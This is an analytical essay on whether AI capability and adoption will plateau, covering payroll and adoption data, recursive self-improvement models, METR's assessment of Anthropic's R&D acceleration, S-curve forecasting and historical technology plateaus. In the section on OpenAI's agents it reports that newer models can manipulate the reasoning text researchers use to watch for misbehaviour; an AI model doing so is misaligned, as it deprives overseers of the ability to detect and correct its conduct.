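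Payroll records can show shifts within firms that a question about total headcount misses. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. This is the clearest sign of AI's effect in the labour data, but it concerns a small group, and other causes may have contributed.

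AI's effect on the whole economy is still hard to find. The AI100 study at Stanford University asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its 2026 panel concluded that AI's impact does not show up in macroeconomic data or in company returns. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the panel as writing that "AI is not yet paying its way." In the McKinsey survey, however, 37% of respondents credited AI with some gain in operating profit. Both findings can be true, because "some gain" may be tiny and the respondents were estimating what profits would have been without AI.

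### What AI companies earn

Revenue has grown faster than the number of users. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times its revenue a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in November. Over roughly the same year, the share of firms using AI in the Census data rose by less than half. Most of the new revenue must therefore come from customers who spend more or customers Anthropic won from rivals.

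Revenue growth is slowing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about 47%, after rising about 144% the quarter before, though 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Fortune reported in December, citing a Wall Street Journal story, that OpenAI's annualized revenue (its current sales rate projected over a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

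Revenue can stay flat while use rises, for example if a company halves its price and its customers buy twice as much. Two months is also too short to distinguish a stall from a pause, or from customers moving to a competitor.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms may have to spend heavily on reorganization before AI makes them more productive. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021, because a graph of productivity dips before it climbs.

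Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $20 million of services a year, or $200,000 each. The firm buys an AI system and assigns ten employees to clean up its records, rewrite its procedures and test the results. The other 90 produce $18 million, so measured productivity falls 10%, to $180,000 per employee. Two years later the reorganization is finished, and all 100 are back at their usual work. They now produce $23 million a year, or $230,000 each, which is 15% more than at the start.

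The statistics are misleading in both periods. Early on, the ten employees produce something valuable, a better-organized firm, but national accounts mostly don't count it as output. Later, that investment raises the firm's output, and the accounts attribute the increase to productivity because they didn't record the investment.

The J-curve explains why a useful technology might not show up in the statistics for years. People could also use it to explain away any disappointing figure indefinitely, so it needs a test. If it is right, firms that reorganized first should see gains first. And if the same firms reorganize but report in 2029 that the 1.4% their executives forecast never arrived, the J-curve will be a poor explanation.

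### Why slow adoption is weak evidence of a ceiling

A Census figure of 25%, executives who use AI for 1.5 hours a week, and no visible effect on national productivity are consistent with two different situations. AI may have nearly stopped improving, with firms finding few uses for it, or it may be improving fast while firms are slow to change.

Evidence favours one explanation over another only as far as it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of a capability ceiling, and that figures like these would appear 80% of the time with a ceiling and 70% of the time without one. By Bayes' rule the chance of a ceiling becomes

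0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.33

These numbers are invented, but they show how little the adoption data should move anyone when both stories predict them.

The past year is an example of the second world. METR measured rapid gains in software, and an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, while the Census figure rose by less than a percentage point a month. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues more generally that slow adoption is evidence about the institutions adopting a technology, and only weak evidence about the technology itself. It also grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035.

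If AI stopped improving tomorrow, adoption could still rise for a decade as firms caught up with what already exists. A rising Census figure in 2030 therefore would not prove that AI was still improving.

### Figures that would point to a ceiling

Firms that adopted AI early are the most informative, because they have already dealt with procurement, training and reorganization. If prices fall and these firms still don't give AI more work, the most likely reason is that it can't do the remaining work well enough. Hours or completed tasks are the right measure, since spending can fall just because prices do.

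One apparent stall has already misled people. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data that seemed to show AI use at the largest firms falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. When Willison updated the chart a year later, use at firms with 250 or more employees had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October under the broader question. The change of wording prevents a direct comparison, but the decline clearly didn't continue. A convincing stall would have to last several quarters under the same question and appear in lightly regulated industries such as software as well as in hospitals.

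How deeply firms use AI would also help distinguish slow adoption from limits in the technology. A company that has used AI for five years and still confines it to drafting and customer service has probably found the product's limits, unless law or contracts keep it out of other work. The time employees spend checking AI output may be an even better sign. Reluctant managers might insist on checks for a year or two after the errors have stopped, but if experienced users in 2031 still found serious errors as often as they do now, that reluctance would no longer explain the checking.

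New companies offer the clearest comparison because they have no old workflows to rebuild. If start-ups that design every process around AI still need nearly as many skilled people as their older rivals for the same output, slow reorganization can't explain the small savings in labor. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more, but we can't tell from higher use how many people those firms can do without.

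## The view that AI-run research will prevent a lasting plateau

Some forecasters expect AI research to speed up while the rest of the economy adapts slowly, because few of the barriers that slow adoption elsewhere apply inside an AI company. They think faster research would overcome almost any obstacle. If LeCun is right that general AI needs a method other than language models, automated researchers could shorten the search for one. If research went twice as fast, the ten or twenty years that Byrnes allows for that search would become five or ten.

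The argument rests on recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the research behind the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term more narrowly, for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and adds that "we are not there yet". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists, mostly avoids the term. It asks when AI alone would be enough to make progress accelerate, with no growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs. Fully automating AI research does not guarantee acceleration, because progress could still slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

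### How the loop speeds up or slows down

Tom Davidson, who writes for the research group Forethought, breaks the loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour. That labour adds to total research effort, to the extent that there is compute to test the new ideas. More effort then produces better AI.

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. Software quality here means how much a model can do with a given amount of compute, so it doubles when a new algorithm matches the old one's performance with half the compute. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

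Suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort per month rises in step with software quality. Each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but the AI now works twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. With r at 1.2 that is about 0.89, and progress accelerates. With r at 0.7 it is about 1.35, and progress slows. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months, a figure chosen only for illustration.

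| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 7.2 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. Even if r is 0.7, almost seven of those doublings come in the first ten years, so an r below 1 rules out runaway growth but still allows a decade of large gains. Software quality here measures efficiency, and it is unclear whether a hundredfold gain would let AI take over a lawyer's job.

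At 1.2, the formula eventually gives an absurd result, because the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 55 months. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can become infinite in this way only if the time for one trip round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. But training and testing a new model takes time, however clever the AI in charge. The same paper finds that growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

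### The compute that experiments need

The formula leaves out data, money and, above all, the compute that researchers use to test ideas. A company could run a million AI researchers and gain little if they all had to wait for the same chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Software progress is proportional to

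(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If compute stays fixed, ten times the labour produces only about 3.5 times the progress. Doubling software quality then raises research effort by a factor of 2^0.55, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. With an r of 1.2, that factor is 1.22 instead of 0.89, so progress slows instead of accelerating. Progress would accelerate only if r exceeded 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Better algorithms would offset part of the compute constraint by reducing the compute that many experiments need, and different exponents would change the threshold.

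In practice AI companies keep buying more chips, so progress can speed up even when r is well below the threshold. The loop has to sustain progress on its own only if compute stops growing. That case matters to anyone who expects a shortage of chips or money to cause a plateau.

Two of the nine economists discussed other limits in a July note for METR (2026). An acceleration could fade, for example, because data ran short or because AI improved at research and development but not at other work. They did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of algorithms.

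### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of this loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

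METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline requests and redact anything not already public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It compared growth in the scores since October 2025 with growth before then, and included models that Anthropic never released. The unreleased models matter because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone would fit another account, in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same.

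| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. All these estimates concern well-specified tasks, so they aren't evidence against Marcus's objection that AI improves mainly where a computer can check the result.

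According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, although they think other factors helped to start it in late 2025. They are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

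The absence of a bottleneck counts most against a plateau, but outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Anthropic had a commercial reason to look fast, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But its earlier public statements, if anything, understated the speedup. In August it told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document stated this less confidently, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the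 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The doubling is therefore unlikely to be hype, but the size of the speedup remains very uncertain.

### What a doubled pace implies

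Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that to double overall progress, AI must have multiplied research labour far more than twofold. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if growth in training compute did not speed up, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she settles on about a tenfold increase in labour.

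Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. Cotra thinks the speed-up could compound as models improve, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli objects that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more research compute once its researchers had more ideas to test. Counting that extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In the model he uses, doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Data on Anthropic's spending on experiments would show how far he is right.

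Even if Cotra is right about the size of the boost, a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. A company that got a single tenfold boost in labour would speed up sharply, then slow down as ideas became harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the point formally with a number much like r, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. Progress can be fast while that number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

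Davidson reached a similar view in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but he considers an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence, only moderately more likely. The doubling is evidence against the view of some economists that scarce compute would cancel out any gain in labour. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, and he says the outcome "could go either way". Even if the acceleration doesn't last, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

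### OpenAI's agents and its 2028 target

Figures OpenAI published in September show that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this figure measures how long agents run, in units of eight hours, so it includes time spent on useless experiments. Kahn therefore overstates it by describing it as more than three days of research output.

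The median researcher spent more than $600 a day running agents, while those at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

OpenAI says it has met its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028 it wants an automated researcher that can set its own questions and run experiments with less supervision. For now, people choose the priorities and judge the results. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers seldom delegate high-level planning. In November OpenAI said that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

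These agents are still tools, but the 2028 system might not be. Its success would show that AI can do one skilled job, and a research job at an AI company is unusually well suited to AI because so much of the work is code.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects limited confidence in monitoring to constrain progress more and more. Researchers now watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that models write out, and newer models can manipulate that text or do without it. He hopes developers will voluntarily slow down until they agree on safety standards. Faster research could produce better monitoring, but it can't prevent a slowdown that developers choose.

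### Naam's case against a runaway

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) makes the fullest recent case against a runaway loop of AI self-improvement. Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but he calculates that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that large gains in what AI systems produce bring much smaller gains in capability. He also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cotra agrees that the boost from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed, but they disagree about whether it will grow fast enough.

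Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's report six weeks later makes that claim hard to maintain in Anthropic's case, although the low end of its range, a factor of 1.1, would barely count as acceleration. Naam's argument about the strength of the loop still holds, because the pace could double even if the loop were far below the threshold. But he offers little support for forecasting a plateau. He expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of almost any other technology, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

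### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Another objection is that past data make r look too high, because many new algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times the compute.

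Analysts usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If training runs grow a thousandfold after someone invents an algorithm, its measured benefit includes the effect of the extra compute. In a software-only acceleration, compute would stay roughly constant and the benefit would be smaller.

Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the error is small. Suppose a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its 2026 model with three times as many. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. If it had used the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 2025's compute, the gain might have been 2.5 times. He suspects that companies compare algorithms every few months, so compute has even less time to grow and distort the result.

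His example is less reassuring than he suggests. A gain of 3.3 times is 1.74 doublings, and a gain of 2.5 times is 1.32, about a quarter fewer. That correction would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.91, turning an acceleration into a slowdown. More frequent comparisons would shrink the correction, but even a small correction matters when r is close to 1. Researchers may also have found some of the 2026 algorithms only because they could experiment with 2026's larger training runs. Retraining on less compute afterwards would not show how many of those algorithms they would have missed without the larger runs.

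### The measurement that would settle r

Davidson wants AI companies to publish the comparison at constant compute. A company would train a model with this year's algorithms and last year's compute, then calculate how much compute last year's algorithms would have needed to match that model. It would also report how much its research effort grew that year, including experiments and the work that AI did.

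Research effort is harder to measure than efficiency, and r depends on it just as much. If efficiency rose 2.5 times while cumulative research effort doubled, r would be 1.3. If effort quadrupled, r would be 0.66. Measures of AI's contribution can differ widely. Cotra estimated that AI multiplied labour tenfold, while OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays.

Controlled trials could narrow the gap. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training script. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a single task with an easily scored result. Trials on a wide range of research tasks, repeated with each new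 generation of models, would show how much extra labour a more capable model supplies. Companies would also have to repeat the efficiency comparison, since r could fall as the easy ideas run out.

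## What the growth curves of earlier technologies can predict

Until AI companies publish such measurements, outsiders have to judge for themselves how long progress will last, and many start from the history of other technologies. A common pattern is the S-curve, in which performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then flattens towards a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic function, which METR also fits to success rates:

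h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here h(t) is performance at time t, for instance an AI time horizon in hours, and L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. While performance is far below the ceiling, it doubles every ln 2 / k years, where k is the growth rate. Performance reaches half the ceiling at the midpoint t0. Growth in hours per year is fastest then and slows afterwards.

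### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

Performance on a logistic curve grows at a proportional rate of k(1 − h/L) a year, where h is current performance, L is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate without a ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, performance therefore grows only 1% more slowly than it would without one. At 10%, a doubling that used to take four months takes about four and a half. Early on, this small slowdown is the only sign of a ceiling.

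Suppose the best AI systems have a time horizon of one hour today and horizons have been doubling every four months. The table compares growth under two possible ceilings with growth that has no ceiling.

| Time | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 7.57 minutes | 7.51 minutes | 7.50 minutes |
| Today | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| In one year | 7.5 hours | 7.9 hours | 8 hours |
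| In two years | 39 hours | 60 hours | 64 hours |
| In three years | 84 hours | 339 hours | 512 hours |

A year ago the two curves with ceilings differed by under 1%, or less than four seconds. No test of AI is nearly that precise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Yet the curve with the lower ceiling predicts that in three years a system will be able to do two weeks of a person's work, while the one with the higher ceiling predicts two months.

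Even perfect data might not help, because real growth need not follow the logistic formula. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow down. Even infinitely many error-free measurements taken before that point could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Early data can also mislead when they come from an unusual group. The first buyers of a new product are enthusiasts, so their purchases are a poor guide to what everyone else will do. If Marcus is right that AI improves mainly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, growth on those tasks may be an equally poor guide to the rest of skilled work.

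### How fitted curves have performed as forecasts

Fitted S-curves usually describe the past well, which makes their forecasts look more reliable than they are. Sandberg and colleagues find that these forecasts tend to put the turning point close to the present, with a ceiling of about twice the current level. In July 2020, for example, a peer-reviewed paper used a logistic model to predict that the COVID-19 pandemic would peak in late October, with about 14 million total infections. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

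In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) measured this bias by generating thousands of noisy S-curves with a known ceiling, cutting each one off early and fitting a curve to the remaining data. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate was 40% of the true value. The bias persisted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve. A second common fitting method gave a median estimate of 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times it. Estimates of the growth rate were about right at every stage when the fitting method suited the noise in the data.

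*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, explains that a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. Noisier data make this worse. The survey recommends trying several fits and preferring the one with the highest ceiling.

Data from late in a growth curve give much better results. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a curve to cumulative US production of crude oil by traditional methods. The data cover 85% of the curve, and the paper puts the uncertainty in the ceiling at only 2.8% either way. But that ceiling applies only to traditional drilling. Companies learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 total American output passed its 1970 record. A precise ceiling for one method can therefore be a bad forecast of what all methods together will achieve.

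People also see ceilings too early when they judge by eye. In late 2024 the columnist Parmy Olson wrote in the Taipei Times that generative models were no longer getting exponentially better, and suggested that AI was on an S-curve. OpenAI's o1, released that December, had a time horizon of about 40 minutes by Lee's account. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, and METR's changes to its tasks can't explain a gap that large. Olson was right that bigger pretraining runs had disappointed. She also mentioned letting models reason for longer before answering, which would replace bigger pretraining runs as the main source of gains.

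A forecaster can do better by learning from many technologies at once. Wagenvoort did this with 120 historical growth records, some of them centuries long, and in tests on past data the forecast ranges contained the true outcome about as often as they should. For solar power, the method gives a median forecast of about 80 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, with a 90% range from 13 to 470. Solar panels have decades of good data and a clear unit of measurement, both of which AI capability lacks, yet the top of that range is still 36 times the bottom.

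### How one S-curve follows another

Growth can stay exponential for decades even if every method behind it levels off. Suppose each new method has a ceiling ten times as high as the last and reaches its midpoint five years later. Total performance then rises about tenfold every five years, so it doubles about every 18 months. If one method arrives five years late, the total stalls for about five years and then climbs again.

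Computer chips are the best-known example. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740 kilohertz (740,000 cycles a second), according to *CPU DB*, a database of processor history. By late 2004 Intel was selling a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,000 times as fast. Clock speed had doubled roughly every 2.7 years for more than three decades.

Clock speeds then nearly stopped rising. As transistors shrank, engineers had lowered their voltage, so chips could run faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. By the mid-2000s the voltage could not fall much further, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. Intel cancelled a planned faster chip, Tejas, in May 2004, and analysts blamed heat and power consumption. Twenty years later Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, only 1.6 times the 2004 speed.

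The chip industry's own experts failed to predict the ceiling on clock speeds even after chips had reached it. Their 2005 roadmap expected speeds to rise about 17% a year through 2022, a fourteenfold increase. The 2007 edition cut the rate to about 8%, and the 2011 edition to 4%. The experts overestimated growth because they had extended an exponential trend, whereas fitted S-curves tend to put the ceiling too low.

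Manufacturers kept fitting more transistors on each chip and used them to build several processors side by side. The Pentium 4 of 2004 had about 125 million transistors, while Nvidia's Blackwell, a 2024 AI chip made of two joined pieces of silicon, has 208 billion. Programmers had to split their programs into parts that could run in parallel, which was hard for some software but suited neural networks very well. Someone who predicted in 2004 that clock speeds would level off would have been right, but wrong to conclude that computers would stop improving.

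It is hard to know which measures of AI progress resemble clock speed. Returns from pretraining probably do, because developers can get gains elsewhere if those returns shrink. The range of work that AI can do unaided is more like the overall performance of computers, since it can grow in several ways. But if all of those ways depend on one missing ability, such as learning on the job, improving other abilities might not be enough.

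### Airliners: flat speed, falling risk

The speed of airliners has been flat for even longer than the speed of chips. Propeller airliners of the mid-1950s, such as the Douglas DC-7, cruised at about 350 miles an hour. The Boeing 707, a jet that entered service in 1958, cruised at well over 500. The Boeing 787 entered service 53 years later and cruises at about 560.

Drag rises steeply as an aircraft nears the speed of sound, so flying a little faster takes a lot more fuel. Engineers knew how to build faster airliners, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned too much fuel to be cheap, and many countries banned sonic booms over land. Cost and noise kept ordinary airliners below the speed of sound, so the plateau in their speed was mostly economic.

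Olson uses aviation as a model for what might happen to AI, because planes became safer, more fuel-efficient and cheaper to run after they stopped getting faster. The safety record supports her. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Flying became about 39 times safer, and nearly all of this improvement came after airliners had reached their present speed.

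The comparison with aviation has an important limit, because a safer airliner still does the same job, while an AI system that makes a thirty-ninth as many serious mistakes might no longer need a person to check its work. If AI reliability improved for long enough, the plateau would end.

### Self-driving cars: the last few per cent

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to go from doing most of a job to doing all of it. In 1995 Navlab 5, a car built at Carnegie Mellon University, steered itself for 98% of a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego while researchers worked the accelerator and brake. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people could use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

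Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Thirty-one years after Navlab 5's trip, the service is a large business but still covers only a small part of the country.

The plateau was a long period in which self-driving technology kept improving and did most of the driving, but still needed a person behind the wheel. The ten-year forecast could come true in the same way, with AI improving every year but still unable to take over most skilled jobs. Automation of office work should move faster, because mistakes there are rarely fatal and developers can test new systems more freely. But driving is one job with fairly stable rules, while the forecast covers a broad range of occupations.

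### Expert systems and the AI winter

The closest precedent is expert systems, an earlier kind of AI program that applied hand-written rules, usually of the form "if this, then that", which engineers compiled by interviewing specialists. They were useful but not general. Digital Equipment Corporation began using one called XCON in 1980 to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Spending on AI grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

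Adding more rules could improve rule-based programs only up to a point. The programs failed on cases their authors had not foreseen and could not learn from those failures, so people had to keep rewriting the rules. The market for specialized computers that ran AI software collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations became good enough and much cheaper. American military funding for AI shrank. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build a new kind of intelligent computer, ended in 1992 without meeting its most ambitious aims. People in the field call these years an AI winter.

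A different method, programs that learned patterns from data, ended the AI winter. Researchers turned to it during the 1990s, and in 2012 a neural network running on graphics chips won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The winter lasted about ten years if recovery means the first useful learning systems, or about twenty-five if it means the return of large investment. Expert systems never recovered as a route to general AI, though companies still use programs built on hand-written rules.

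LeCun and Byrnes make a similar case about language models. The parallel is imperfect because developers could improve an expert system only by writing more rules, while language models have gained new abilities as they grew. Far more people are also looking for alternative methods now. In the late 1980s, a researcher with a promising new method might have struggled to find any funding, whereas investors now put large sums into companies such as LeCun's.

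### Electrification

Economists often compare AI with electricity, which was adopted slowly. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not reach half until about 1920. The motor was a finished invention for most of that time, so electrification supports Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption but not a forecast that AI will stop improving.

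### Why famous plateaus make a poor base rate

Clock speeds have been nearly flat for over twenty years and airliner speeds for over sixty. Both plateaus have lasted because physics made further gains too expensive and engineers put their effort into other improvements. The AI winter, by contrast, ended when researchers found a better method, and Waymo removed the driver from its cars through years of gradual work on unusual situations.

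These cases make a ten-year plateau look normal partly because they are famous. People remember a stall that lasts for decades and forget one that lasts eighteen months, like the disappointment with pretraining in 2024. The list also leaves out technologies that kept improving, such as solar panels, which have been getting cheaper for about half a century. A fair base rate (the share of similar cases that plateaued) would require choosing technologies by a rule that ignores how they turned out.

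In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) tracked 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, batteries, printers and computer memory. For each technology, they recorded the performance of the best product on sale each year, using a single measure such as light per watt. They then withheld the latest five years of data and tested which model predicted them best.

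In one study, a logistic curve had a median error of 0.27 on a logarithmic scale, and an exponential curve had 0.45. Assuming no change did better than either, at 0.24. The study's own model, in which performance stays flat for a while and then jumps, had the lowest error, at 0.20. Many technologies apparently improve in steps, so a flat stretch of a few years is common and doesn't mean that the technology has reached its limit.

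The model also estimates the average wait between improvements. The median across the 25 technologies is about 4.5 years. Incandescent bulbs, arc lamps, gas-discharge lamps and optical storage have average waits of more than ten years, which gives a rough rate for long stalls of 4 in 25, or 16%.

That figure may be too high or too low for AI. It may be too high because it describes single methods, while the plateau forecast covers every AI method and fails if any one of them succeeds. Three of the four slow technologies are lamps, for example, yet the average wait for LEDs was only 3.6 years, so the best available lighting could improve while older lamps did not. Sood and colleagues also found that newer technologies tend to have shorter waits. But the figure may be too low because they counted any improvement, however small, so a decade of tiny gains that would be a plateau in AI would appear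 in their data as steady progress.

Someone who expects AI to automate its own research might reject all of these precedents, because technologies such as lamps did not help to invent their successors. Chips are a partial exception, since engineers have used computers to design new processors since long before 2004, and each generation gave them more computing power for designing the next. Clock speeds still levelled off, because better design tools could not stop small transistors from leaking current. Faster AI research would prevent a plateau only if research could overcome the obstacle.

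## Whether benchmark scores show progress levelling off

On most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers run on each new model, the best scores climb steeply and then flatten. Any test with a maximum score produces this shape, even when models improve at a steady rate, so the flattening alone doesn't show that progress is levelling off.

### Why every test with a maximum flattens

Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year, and its score is a logistic function of its ability minus the test's difficulty. The model scores 50% when the two are equal.

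| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% | |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 7 | 4 | 98% | 3 points |

Ability rose by the same amount every year, but progress would seem from the scores alone to have sped up in year 3 and nearly stopped by year 7. Near the top of the scale, the error rate is more informative because it still falls by more than half each time, from 12% to 5% to 2%. It stops being informative once most of the remaining errors are mistakes in the test itself. If the answer key is wrong on 4% of the questions, a perfect model scores only 96%.

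### How many benchmarks have saturated

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and current results. They then added widely cited tests and some that filled gaps, such as multilingual ones. The final 60 were between one month and nine and a half years old.

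Their saturation index compares the best score on a test, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

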